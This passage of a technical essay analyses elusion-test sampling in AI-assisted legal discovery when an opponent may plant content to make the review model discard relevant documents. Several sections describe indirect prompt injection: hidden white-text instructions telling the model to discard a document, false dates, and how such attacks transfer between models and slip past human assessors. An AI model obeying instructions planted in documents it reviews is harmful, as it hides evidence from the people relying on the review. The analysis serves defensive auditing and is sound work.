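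If the timetable allows, it is simplest to wait for the last instalment and draw one sample from all the discards. The opponent has finished reacting by then, so the ordinary bound of 896 applies.

If the 450,000 discards arrive in five instalments of 90,000 and the team can't wait for the last one, the assessors can label a sample of 300 from each as it arrives. The team can then calculate a separate bound for each instalment with at most a 1% chance of failing, so the chance that any of the five fails is at most 5%. Each instalment is fixed before its sample is drawn, so the 1% holds whatever the opponent learned from earlier instalments. If the five samples contain no missed documents, the bound is about 1,370 missed documents per instalment, or 6,850 in total. That is more than seven times the bound from a single final sample with the same number of labels. Getting the total back down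 to about 900 would take roughly 2,300 labels per instalment.

If nobody knows how many instalments there will be, the team can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving. The total never exceeds 5%, but later instalments need larger samples for the same bound.

A team that expects to find nothing can do much better. Before the first delivery, it commits to sampling one discard in 300 from every instalment, and to claiming a bound only if every sample is clean. An inequality in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's paper implies that an instalment with m relevant discards gives a clean sample with probability at most (299/300)^m. Each relevant discard therefore multiplies the chance of a clean record by at most 299/300, whichever instalment it is in. The opponent can respond to a clean sample by planting more, but the same factor applies to each addition. Once the total number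 of relevant discards passes 897, the chance of a clean record is below 5%.

Under this rule, a single relevant document in any sample leaves the team with no bound. The team can prepare for this by reserving part of the error allowance for separate bounds. Reserving 1% and leaving 4% for the all-clean rule raises the limit only from 897 to 964.

The team may also want to look at the labels as they come in and decide whether to continue. It can do this with a confidence sequence, but not with an ordinary bound, which assumes a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, and there is a 95% probability that all of them are correct, so the team can stop whenever it likes.

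In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method, the team must assign some probability to every possible value of M before seeing any labels. It updates those probabilities after each label and keeps every value whose original probability is less than 20 times its updated one. For the true value of M, the ratio of the original probability to the updated one starts at 1 and does not grow on average, like the running number in the election audit, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the original probabilities are poorly chosen, the bounds are wider but still valid.

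In the running example, the upper bound on M depends heavily on the guess. If the guess treats every value from zero to 450,000 as equally likely, a clean sample of 1,500, meaning one with no relevant documents, gives a bound of about 3,080. If the guess favours low values and averages about 300, the bound is about 1,100. Both bounds are higher than the 896 from a sample of fixed size, but the team can keep sampling after a disappointing result. With the second guess, one relevant document among the first 1,500 gives a bound of about 1,850, which falls to about 950 if the next 1,500 are clean.

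*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) applies this method to election audits. The auditors confirm the winner once all plausible values of the winner's vote share are above one half, and they can keep sampling afterwards without raising the risk limit. The ballots do not change during sampling, and neither do the documents within a single instalment. A new instalment changes the set of documents, so it needs a new confidence sequence with its own share of the error allowance. The team also needs a new sequence if it improves its prompt and reruns an earlier instalment. Using the improved prompt only on later instalments requires no additional sequence, because nobody has sampled them yet.

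## How many planted documents can a clean sample miss?

Even if an opponent chooses every document, the elusion test's upper bound will be wrong at most 5% of the time. But the opponent can keep the number of planted documents well below that bound. A clean sample of 1,500 is strong evidence that there aren't 5,000 suppressed emails, but very weak evidence that there aren't 20.

### Twenty-one emails

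The patent dispute between Qualcomm and Broadcom, which Guha and colleagues used to illustrate poisoning, shows that even a few documents can matter. Qualcomm could not have sued over its two patents if it had helped the JVT standards body write the video standard that Broadcom's products followed, and it denied having done so. The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008) describes what happened during the trial in January 2007. A Qualcomm lawyer preparing a witness searched the witness's laptop for the name of a JVT mailing list and found 21 emails from 2002. The legal team decided not to hand them over. Four days later, another Qualcomm lawyer told the judge there was no evidence that anyone had sent an email to the list. The witness then admitted under cross-examination that she had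 received some. Qualcomm lost the right to enforce the patents and had to pay Broadcom about $9.3 million in fees and costs.

Qualcomm withheld its emails. Suppose it had handed them over instead, with planted content in each one that made Broadcom's model discard it. An opponent might prefer this, because it could say later that it had disclosed everything. In the running example, the 21 emails would sit among 450,000 discards, and each would have a 1-in-300 chance of being in the sample. If the opponent suppresses k emails, the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

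1 − C(450,000 − k, 1,500) / C(450,000, 1,500), or roughly 1 − (299/300)^k

For 21 emails, that is 6.8%.

| Suppressed documents among 450,000 discards | Chance that a sample of 1,500 contains at least one | Labels needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 427,500 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 203,000 |
| 21 | 6.8% | 59,800 |
| 100 | 28% | 13,300 |
| 300 | 63% | 4,500 |
| 900 | 95% | 1,500 |

People would have to label about 60,000 discards to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 21 emails. That sample would be larger than the set of 50,000 documents the model marked relevant.

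After the Qualcomm trial, the company searched more employees' email archives and found over 46,000 documents that Broadcom had requested and never received. If all of those had been among the 450,000 discards, a sample of 1,500 would almost certainly have included at least one. A fact that appears in thousands of documents is hard to suppress because the opponent has to steer the model on nearly all of them. Sampling is weak when only a few people wrote the damaging fact down.

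### Why a cleverer audit does not help

A team might hope to catch 21 emails with fewer labels by choosing each document in light of what it has already seen. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this can save very little. Let N₀ be the number of discards, and suppose an audit is meant to rule out m or more missed documents. It has to meet two requirements:

- If the pile contains m or more relevant documents, the audit wrongly rules this out with probability at most δ.
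- If the pile contains none, the audit passes it with probability at least 1 − β.

Any such audit, when run on a pile with no relevant documents, must label at least this many discards on average:

(1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m

With m = 21, δ = 5% and an audit that always passes a clean pile (β = 0), the minimum is about 20,400 labels. This minimum applies even to audits that choose documents one at a time and can stop at any point, and labelling every marked document as well doesn't lower it.

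The proof compares a pile of 450,000 discards containing nothing relevant with the same pile after 21 discards, picked at random, are changed to relevant. Let T be the number of discards the audit labels in the first pile. Each of those has a 21-in-450,000 chance of being one of the 21, so the chance that the audit labels any of the 21 is at most 21T / 450,000. If it labels none of them, it gets the same labels, makes the same choices and reaches the same conclusion on both piles, and that conclusion is wrong for the second. The audit may be wrong only 5% of the time, so 21T / 450,000 has to be at least 0.95 on average. Choosing documents adaptively doesn't help, because every label is "not relevant" until the first relevant document turns up, which gives no hint about where to look next.

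An ordinary random sample needs about 59,800 labels, nearly three times that minimum. The gap comes from a shortcut in the proof, which adds up the 21 chances as though they could not overlap. For an audit that always passes a clean pile, we can use the exact chance of missing all 21. That chance falls steeply with the first labels and more slowly with later ones, so an audit that varies how many documents it labels is more likely to miss all 21 than one that always labels the average number. The true minimum for such an audit is therefore about 59,800 labels, which the ordinary sample achieves.

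The theorem applies to audits that must be right wherever the relevant documents are. A team willing to assume something about where an opponent would hide them can use fewer labels, but its guarantee then holds only if the assumption is true.

### Padding the collection

The number of labels depends on N₀ / m. The opponent picks m by deciding how many documents to suppress, and it can raise N₀ by sending more material.

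Suppose the opponent adds 4.5 million irrelevant documents and the model correctly discards them all. A clean sample of 1,500 still puts elusion below 0.2%, so a report that quotes only this percentage would be unchanged. But the discard pile now holds 4.95 million documents, so the upper bound on missed documents rises from about 900 to about 9,900. The lower bound on recall falls from 97.8% to 80%, and the chance of drawing at least one of the 21 emails falls from 6.8% to 0.6%. The assessors would have to label about 16,500 documents to bring the upper bound back to 900.

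Burying opponents in "reams of irrelevant documents" was a familiar tactic before any of this software existed, according to *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* by Guha, Henderson and Zambrano. In their earlier article, Guha and colleagues cite a court that sanctioned a party for a data dump combined with deleting relevant emails, but they add that much gamesmanship does not break the text of the rules.

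The best figures on how an oversized production affects the party receiving it come from *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Passengers had sued several airlines for conspiring to restrain trade, and United used technology-assisted review (TAR) to choose which documents to hand over. One business day before the deadline, United reported an estimated recall of 85% and precision of 58%. The plaintiffs calculated from United's validation sample that recall was closer to 97.4% and precision closer to 16.7%. United eventually agreed that it had misreported the original figures. It had handed over more than 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were responsive.

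Even with 70 lawyers reading, the plaintiffs could not finish in time. They already used a TAR tool to decide what to read first, but concluded that even with more training it was unlikely to filter out the millions of irrelevant documents. The judge gave them six more months. She called the cause a "glitch" and declined to rule on whether United had "dumped" documents on them, so the case is not evidence of deliberate padding.

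Low precision in one side's production can greatly weaken the other side's elusion test. Suppose the plaintiffs had used a model that sorted the production perfectly, leaving 2.9 million discards. A clean sample of 1,500 discards would then have set an upper limit of about 5,800 missed documents. If the same 600,000 responsive documents had come in a production with 58% precision, there would have been about 434,000 discards and the limit would have been about 870.

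The reviewing party can respond to padding by stating the bound as a number of documents, which makes the effect of the padding visible. It can also collapse exact duplicates, since one label settles the relevance of every identical copy. The opponent then has to vary the filler, which is easy with drafts or automatic emails. To stop varied filler from raising the bound, the sample has to grow in proportion to the collection.

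### The opponent's best number

How many documents should an opponent suppress if it knows that the team will sample 1,500 discards? Suppose that a single discovery exposes everything, because the team investigates, recognises the trick and finds the other documents that use it. If the opponent plants k documents, the expected number that stay hidden is:

k × (1 − n/N₀)^k

Planting more documents raises the number that could go undetected but lowers the chance that the sample misses them all. With n = 1,500 and N₀ = 450,000, planting 100 leaves an expected 72 undetected, planting 300 leaves 110, and planting 900 leaves 45. The adversary's best choice is about N₀/n, or 300. The sample then misses all 300 with probability (299/300)^300, which is about 37%.

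If the team doubles the sample to 3,000 documents, the opponent's best number to plant drops to 150, and the expected number that stay hidden drops to 55. The chance that the sample misses all 150 is still 37%.

Most litigants, however, would care more about hiding the most damaging documents than about hiding as many as possible. Each extra hidden document multiplies the chance that the sample misses them all by 299/300. An opponent working down from the most damaging document should therefore stop when the next one is less than 1/299 as damaging as all those already hidden combined. If all the documents are equally damaging, this rule gives about 300 again. If 21 of them carry nearly all the damage, the opponent stops soon after the 21st, and the sample misses every hidden document about 93% of the time. The sample therefore does little to discourage hiding the few documents that matter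 most, though it does discourage hiding many more.

The assumption that one discovery exposes everything favors the reviewing party. A relevant document in the sample could be an ordinary mistake, so the team may not check it for planted content. The opponent could also use a different trick in each document, so that finding one doesn't expose the others. If each discovery exposed only the document discovered, the opponent would lose about one in 300 suppressed documents and might as well suppress everything. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from the team's investigation of each miss.

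Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963 devised the first ones to study how the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor arms control agreements, and Borch applied the idea to auditing accounts in 1990, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect, and the other side, which can count the inspections, cheats in at most one period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) notes that an identified violator may then face much tighter surveillance, which resembles the assumption that finding one planted document exposes the rest.

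*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that makes the other side decide to obey. That is a lower standard than proving that nothing is hidden, and a sample might meet it if the penalty were large enough. Let W be what the opponent gains if all 21 emails stay hidden, and P what it loses if the sample exposes them. With a sample of 1,500, the opponent gains on average by hiding them whenever 0.932 × W is greater than 0.068 × P, so the penalty would have to be about 14 times the gain to deter it. A penalty the size of the $9.3 million award against Qualcomm would deter only a party that stood to gain less than about $670,000.

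If the penalty equaled the gain, the team would need an even chance of detection, which takes about 14,600 labels, roughly a quarter of the 60,000 needed for a 95% chance. Deterrence also works only if the opponent knows about the sample beforehand. *Recursive Inspection Games* explains that an inspector who can commit to a strategy in advance does better than one who cannot. The reviewing party can safely announce how many discards it will label, as long as it keeps secret which ones.

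Other auditors have much better odds of finding a given fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those it inspects. A given faulty control has a 32% chance of discovery in one audit and a 69% chance over three yearly audits. A given email among 450,000 discards has a 0.33% chance of discovery in a sample of 1,500, and it would take about 350 separate samples of that size to reach 69%.

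### Counting documents and weighing them

Lawyers often accept recall of 75%, which in the running example would allow about 13,300 missed documents alongside the 40,000 found. Guha and colleagues point out that a party trying to hide something only has to make sure its worst documents are among those the recall target allows it to miss. A limit of 900 missed documents is stricter, but 21 emails would still fit well within it.

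A random sample cannot put an upper limit on the importance of the documents the review missed. Two discard piles could each contain 21 missed emails in the same positions, routine and barely relevant in the first pile but decisive in the second. A random draw misses all 21 about 93% of the time in either pile, and the assessors then see the same 1,500 irrelevant documents. Any limit the team calculates from that sample must be the same for both piles, so it would have to be high enough for the second, and no limit is high enough if one document's importance has no cap. Before the Qualcomm trial, Broadcom's only evidence of Qualcomm's early involvement in the JVT was one list of email addresses that included the witness's.

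Financial auditors can get around this problem because each invoice has a recorded amount. They give large invoices a higher chance of selection, and since a company cannot overstate an invoice by more than its recorded amount, they can calculate an upper limit on the total monetary overstatement. A discarded email has no such figure, so the team would have to read it to know how much it matters.

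The team can still use a rough guess, for example by checking important categories separately, since an overall figure can hide a failure in one of them. In an example from Guha and colleagues, a review finds 700 of 800 relevant reports but only 50 of 200 relevant emails, so overall recall is 75% while recall for emails is 25%. They recommend measuring each category, but warn that this becomes infeasible when a category contains too few relevant documents. The running example has the same difficulty. If one witness's mailbox supplied 3,000 of the discards, a random sample of 1,500 would include about 10 of them. Even if all 10 were labeled clean, the mailbox could still contain more than 700 missed documents.

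Suppose the team shifts its sampling towards the discards most likely to include important documents. It samples 750 of the 9,000 discards from the central witnesses during the key months, and another 750 from the remaining 441,000 discards.

| | Equal chances for all 450,000 | Half the labels on the 9,000 priority discards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing any of 21 emails, if all are in the priority group | 6.8% | 84% |
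| Chance of drawing any of 21 emails, if none are in the priority group | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Upper bound on all missed documents after a clean sample | About 900 | About 1,760 |

If the guess is right, the team's chances improve greatly for the same number of labels, but if it is wrong, they fall by about half. The overall upper bound nearly doubles because the opponent could have put everything in the group that the team sampled lightly. The bound is still valid as long as the team draws at random within each group and gives every discard some chance of selection.

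Assessors can read a small enough group in full. If they read all 9,000 priority discards, they will find every relevant document in that group, provided they recognise it. No other method here can rule out a single decisive email in the group, but reading the group in full provides no evidence about the other 441,000 documents.

An opponent can often predict which witnesses and months the team will consider important, and it supplies the sender names and dates the team would use to sort the discards. A false date could both mislead the model and move an email out of the priority group. The team should define its groups using facts from other sources, such as testimony or third-party documents. Sampling by a suspicion score has the same weakness, because the score also depends on what the opponent wrote.

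Someone who knows the case can find documents that random sampling would probably miss. An earlier message had welcomed the witness to a mailing list, and Qualcomm's lawyer found the 21 emails by searching for the list's name.

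## What happens if the people checking the sample are deceived or mistaken?

Every bound so far assumes that the assessor labels documents correctly. If the sample includes one of the 21 emails and the assessor labels it not relevant, the team records a clean sample even though it contained a relevant email. Assessors may make this error because they are tired, they understand relevance differently from the lead lawyer, or the opponent has deceived them. Ordinary mistakes weaken the bound only moderately, but deception can make it useless for the documents that matter most.

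### How often assessors disagree

In 2026 the law firm Redgrave had a team of contract lawyers and a generative AI tool each review the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert then labelled a random 1,000 of them without seeing anyone else's decisions, and judged 73 relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the contract lawyers judged relevant.

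The expert probably missed some relevant documents too. In *Results Are In*, Keeling, who co-wrote the study, says the expert later re-read 151 documents that the AI tool had marked relevant and the expert had not. This time the expert could see the tool's reasoning, and changed 10 of the labels to relevant. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that if those changes were right, the first reading missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. No second expert checked the changes, so the expert may have made them only because the tool's reasoning was persuasive.

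Researchers often measure agreement between two assessors by overlap, the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one does. Cormack and Grossman collect earlier results in which overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When one archivist labelled the same documents twice, overlap between his two sets of labels ranged from 0.602 to 0.806. If two assessors call equally many documents relevant, an overlap of J means that each recognises 2J / (1 + J) of the other's relevant documents. On that assumption, the professionals would recognise 27% to 52% of each other's relevant documents, and the archivist would recognise 75% to 89% of those he had marked relevant in his other pass.

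*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports on barristers reviewing documents for a billion-dollar Irish lawsuit over a failed insurer. Pairs of barristers with the same briefing agreed on between 56% and 97% of documents, depending on the category. These percentages are higher than the overlap figures partly because they include documents that both people rejected. If two assessors each call 1% of a collection relevant, they can agree on 98% of it without agreeing on any relevant document.

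The barristers often disagreed widely. In one category, their ratings on a four-point scale differed by two or more points for over 20% of the documents. Some reviewers also drifted from the written definition of relevance. In a team of four, one reviewer was still marking 86% of each batch relevant after the other three had fallen to 3%.

Drift of that kind produces too many relevant labels, but Harbison and colleagues found that elusion tests led reviewers to mark too few documents relevant. A party checking its own review wants high recall, so its assessors have a reason to find nothing relevant in the discards. In six categories, the researchers compared the elusion test with a broader method that also sampled the other parts of the review. When the original reviewers did the elusion test, it gave a higher recall estimate than the broader method in five of the six. Using a new pair of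 reviewers did not fix the problem. In one category, they estimated recall at 93%, compared with 43% from the broader method.

A party reviewing its opponent's documents has less reason than the producing party to want a sample with no relevant documents, but its assessors may still stop expecting to find any after several hundred irrelevant emails. A vague definition of relevance would affect them as much as it would the producing party's assessors. In one ambiguous category of the Irish review, assessors could justify rejecting almost everything, and the two elusion tests gave recall estimates of 98% and 100%.

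Some human errors are in documents that the elusion test never samples. Cameron reports that the Redgrave contract lawyers estimated recall at 100% by checking the documents they had set aside, while the expert's labels put it at 64%. Cormack and Grossman's figures suggest an explanation. The software had found about 97% of the documents the expert called relevant, and the contract lawyers then rejected about a third of them. A sample of what the software discarded would not contain those rejected documents. In the running example, the team should therefore also sample the 10,000 marked documents that its lawyers rejected, as the *Broiler Chicken* protocol requires.

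### Correcting the bound

Let s be the share of the M relevant documents in the discard pile that assessors would label relevant if they read the whole pile, and let R be the number of discards they would label relevant. The elusion test limits R, because the team counts labels. R is at least s × M, so if U is the upper bound from the sample:

M ≤ R / s ≤ U / s

At s = 0.7, the clean-sample bound rises from 896 documents to 896 / 0.7, or 1,280, and recall could be as low as 96.9% instead of 97.8%. The same division works when the sample is not clean, so if reviewers find three relevant documents in the sample, the bound is about 3,320 instead of 2,322. The team would need to label about 2,140 discards to bring the clean-sample bound back to about 900.

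| Share of the missed documents that assessors recognise (s) | An example of assessors near this level | Bound on M after a clean sample of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The assumption behind the earlier bounds | 896 |
| 88% | The Redgrave expert, at best | 1,020 |
| 70% | | 1,280 |
| 66% | The Redgrave contract lawyers | 1,360 |
| 27% | The professional reviewers with the lowest overlap | 3,280 |
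| 10% | | 8,960 |
| 0% | Assessors whom the opponent has completely deceived | No limit below 450,000 |

Assessors who wrongly call an irrelevant document relevant only raise R, so the bound stays valid but gets looser. Teams will want to re-check any relevant label in an otherwise clean sample. Re-checking lowers s if it overturns correct labels as well as wrong ones, so the formula must use the value of s that applies after re-checking.

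A larger sample could therefore make up for ordinary human error, which would raise the bound by about half if the assessors were as unreliable as the contract lawyers. But s is an average over all the missed documents, and the opponent may care about very few of them. Suppose the discards contain 900 ordinary misses, of which assessors would recognise 72%, and 21 decisive emails that the opponent has written so that assessors would recognise none of them. The average is still about 70%, and the formula remains valid for the total of 921. But no sample would reveal any of the 21, even if the assessors read all 450,000 discards.

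If every missed document is of that kind, s is zero and the formula gives no limit. The team cannot learn this from the sample, because a pile with 21,000 such documents would produce the same labels as a pile with none.

### What the model reads and what the assessor sees

Whether planted content lowers s depends on who can perceive it. Breitinger and colleagues divide readers into people, language models, and software tools that extract data by fixed rules. People can miss content that a model reads, such as hidden white text. They can also read content that a text-only model never receives, such as a paragraph saved as a picture.

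For the elusion test, a gap of this kind can be good news:

| Content of a relevant document | Model | Assessor looking at the page | Result if the document is in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text telling the model to discard it | Obeys | Sees only the genuine email | The team counts a miss |
| Damaging paragraph saved as a picture | Receives no text | Reads the paragraph | The team counts a miss |
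| Visible false date that puts it outside the dispute | Believes the date | Believes the date | No trace |
| Damaging remark in a hidden comment field | May or may not receive it | Does not see it | No trace |

An instruction hidden in white text cannot influence an assessor who never sees it, so the assessor's label stays reliable. Breitinger and colleagues warn that human review is a weak safeguard in forensic work because examiners often see the evidence only through the model's answer and tend to accept that answer. An elusion test avoids this problem as long as assessors read the sampled documents themselves.

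A false statement is more dangerous when it leads the assessor to the same wrong answer as the model, but it will not always mislead them. In the demonstration where a note relabelled photographs of rhinoceroses as triceratops, anyone who opened the photographs could have seen that the note was wrong. When the researchers gave two models the pictures as well as the note, one rejected the note. They also cite an experiment in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. An opponent would do better with a claim that can't be checked against the document itself, such as a date, an author or a project name.

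### Using a language model as the assessor

A language model could label the sample far more cheaply than lawyers can, and might do it quite well on ordinary documents. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites research in which models' relevance labels correlated strongly with trained people's and were generally better than crowdworkers', but it still calls heavy reliance on them risky. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that models call more passages relevant than people do, so their "not relevant" labels are more reliable than their "relevant" ones. This would suit an elusion test, where wrongly labelling a document "not relevant" is the worse error.

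However, s describes only the documents the first model missed, and a second model may well miss the same ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two answers was better. Each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

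If two models each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is:

e + ρ × (1 − e)

With e = 8% and ρ = 0.56, a second model that is right 92% of the time overall would catch only about 40% of the first model's errors. If relevance review behaved the same way, s would be about 0.4 and the clean-sample bound would be about 2,200. Comparing answers is a different task from judging relevance, so these figures are only a rough guide.

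Several AI judges provide less information than the same number of independent judges would, because their errors are correlated. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller open models, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even lower figure for nine judges from seven model families.

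Choosing another supplier may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models in general. Hossain and colleagues found roughly the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. Only pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation, to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge model.

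Those studies concern ordinary errors, but planted instructions can also work on more than one model, especially if the attacker developed them against a strong one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 44 attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Those attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B also worked on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) found the same asymmetry on web tasks. Injections that worked on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

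Computer-generated strings seem to transfer less well between models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings optimised against a small Qwen model succeeded 25% to 36% of the time against a larger Qwen model, but at most 8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models in all three studies are now old, but the pattern gives a team reason to choose an assessor model that resists attacks better than the reviewing model does. Pairing a cheap reviewer with a strong assessor is safer than the reverse, unless the opponent prepared for the assessor.

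The second model is independent here only if it is no more likely to miss a document that the first model missed than one the first model caught. Giving the second model an image of each page instead of the extracted text would remove one shared cause of misses, because ordinary white-on-white text would not show up in the image. But Breitinger and colleagues note that a model can read low-contrast text that people overlook in an image. A visible false statement would still reach both models.

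The team would also have to measure the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted labels, but for an elusion test that set needs to include documents the first model missed. If M were 900, people would find about three such documents in a random sample of 1,500 discards, far too few to estimate s. A model can help choose which discards people read, but the bound must still be calculated from the people's labels.

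### Blinding, second views and second labels

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) stress in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that recall estimates are valid only if the relevance labels are independent of the review being tested. They say that parties seldom meet this condition in litigation, where the same decisions may be used to train the software, determine when to stop and then validate the result. They propose building blinded assessment into the review as it runs, so that the team can compare the software fairly with a full human review. They demonstrate two ways of doing this in litigation over the collapse of an insurer.

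The shuffling in Grossman and Cormack's model protocol serves the same purpose at the end of a review. In an ordinary elusion test, even a fresh pair of assessors knows that every document comes from the discard pile, which may be why the fresh pairs in the Irish review did no better.

When an opponent supplied the documents, blinding is also useful because it hides the model's explanation from the assessor. A model that follows a hidden instruction in an email might also describe the email as a routine scheduling note, and an assessor who reads that description first may agree. The Redgrave expert's 10 changed labels show that such explanations can change an expert's mind. All 10 changes were towards relevance, and nobody tested whether the tool's explanations could also have persuaded the expert to change a correct label.

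Shuffling also lets the team estimate s. Suppose it mixes in 100 documents that the lead lawyer has already confirmed as relevant, and the assessors recognise 80. The exact lower limit on their recognition rate for documents like these is 70.8%, at 97.5% confidence. At the same confidence, the clean sample limits R to about 1,105. Dividing 1,105 by 0.708 gives a bound of about 1,560 missed documents, with 95% confidence overall. This bound assumes that the 100 documents are similar to the ones the model missed. They may be easier to recognise, because the model found them, and they don't test how assessors would handle a convincing false date.

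Assessors could also look at both the page and the extracted text. Breitinger and colleagues note that white text in a PDF is plainly visible to an examiner who reads the text that forensic software extracts. They ran no tests with examiners, so their work doesn't show how often people would notice it. Reading the extracted text would also help assessors find damaging remarks in hidden fields, provided the software extracts them, and would let the team see when a document the AI missed contained an instruction to the AI.

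The assessor should label the page before reading the extracted text, because the text might contain a false claim about the document that could influence the assessor as well as the AI. The team should count the document as relevant if either the page or the text shows that it is. Software can compare the two for every document, but it will not detect a false statement that appears identically in both.

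A second assessor can re-label part of the sample. In the Irish review, each barrister also labelled 10% of their partner's documents, which quickly exposed reviewers whose labels were diverging but did not stop the divergence. Senior lawyers who checked the same documents disagreed with the barristers about as much as the barristers disagreed with each other, so a third opinion did not settle who was right. It is again safer to count a document as relevant if either assessor says so.

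If two assessors each recognise 70% of relevant documents and their mistakes are independent, together they recognise 91%. Having both label all 1,500 discards would lower the clean-sample bound from 1,280 to about 985. Using the extra 1,500 labels on new discards instead would lower it to about 640, if that sample were also clean. Second labels are therefore more useful for estimating s, the share of relevant documents an assessor recognises, than for tightening the bound. A small subsample is enough for that estimate if it contains plenty of relevant documents.

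Grossman and Cormack suggest a more thorough version, which they said in 2020 nobody had yet used. Two equally qualified teams label the same sample, and one team's labels serve as the standard. If the review matches or beats the other team's recall and precision against that standard, it was about as good as having people read everything.

That comparison would not expose a false statement that deceives both teams. To catch a false date, an assessor needs evidence the opponent did not supply, such as a third party's copy of the memo or testimony about when someone wrote it.

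## Can detectors and targeted sampling reduce the number of documents people must check?

Human labels are the expensive part of an elusion test. If people label a sample of 1,500 discards and find no missed documents, the upper bound on missed documents is about 900. They would have to label about 60,000 to be likely to draw one of 21 suppressed emails. Software can examine all 450,000 discards for the cost of the computing and flag the suspicious ones for people to check. If it recognises the planted content, people will find that content with far fewer labels. The guaranteed upper bound barely changes, though, because the opponent may have used content that the software does not recognise.

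### Sampling the suspicious documents more heavily

In stratified sampling, a team divides the discard pile into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It can use a detector's suspicion score to form the groups and then sample the most suspicious group heavily. The results need weights, because a document from a lightly sampled group stands for many more unread documents. If group h contains Nₕ documents, and the team labels nₕ of them and finds xₕ relevant, the estimate for the whole pile is:

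estimated M = sum over all groups of Nₕ × xₕ / nₕ

Zhang and colleagues used this design to check their two résumé detectors, counting hidden text instead of relevant documents.

| Group | Résumés | Number people checked | Real cases they found | Estimated real cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Only the first flagged | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
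| Only the second flagged | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither flagged | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates add up to about 724 real cases. Without weighting, the 201 cases among the 385 checked résumés would suggest that more than half of all 62,029 résumés contained hidden text. The last row adds nothing to the estimate but accounts for most of the upper bound, because finding no cases in a sample of 100 is still consistent with up to about 1,800 cases in that group.

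To get a guaranteed bound, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari split the error allowance among the groups, calculate an exact upper bound for each, and add the bounds. Suppose the detector flags 5,000 of the 450,000 discards. The team samples 500 of those and 1,000 of the other 445,000, allows a 2.5% chance of error for each group, and finds nothing relevant. The flagged group could then contain up to about 37 missed documents and the unflagged group up to about 1,640, or roughly 1,675 in total.

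The team can get a somewhat better limit by committing in advance to claim a bound only if both samples are clean, as with instalments. Each relevant discard, whichever group it is in, then multiplies the chance of two clean samples by at most 444/445, so the limit is about 1,330. That is still worse than the 898 the team would get by spreading the same 1,500 labels evenly over the pile.

### When the opponent avoids the flags

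A larger plan is to read all 5,000 flagged discards and sample 1,500 of the other 445,000. If reviewers find nothing relevant, the flagged discards add zero to the upper bound on relevant documents among the discards, and the rest add about 888. Labelling the extra 5,000 documents lowers the bound from 898 to about 888.

| Plan | Labels | Bound on missed documents if all labels are clean | Chance of finding any of 21 emails if the detector flags them all | Chance if it flags none of them |
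|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole pile | 1,500 | 898 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| All 5,000 flagged discards, plus a random sample of the rest | 6,500 | 888 | 100% | 6.8% |
| Larger random sample of the whole pile | 6,500 | 207 | 26% | 26% |

The bound has to hold however the missed documents are arranged, even if all of them are outside the flagged group. Reading the 5,000 flagged documents shows only that those documents, about 1% of the pile, are harmless, so the bound falls by about 1%. Ruling out m missed documents still takes at least roughly N₀/m labels, because a detector's flags are not labels.

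Reading the flagged documents may still be the best use of the team's time. The team's chance of finding the 21 emails rises from 6.8% to 100% if the detector works on them, and does not fall otherwise. But if the team reads only the flagged discards and skips the random sample, it can't put a useful limit on what the review missed, for the same reason that it can't do so with labels from the marked set.

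### How well detectors work on contracts

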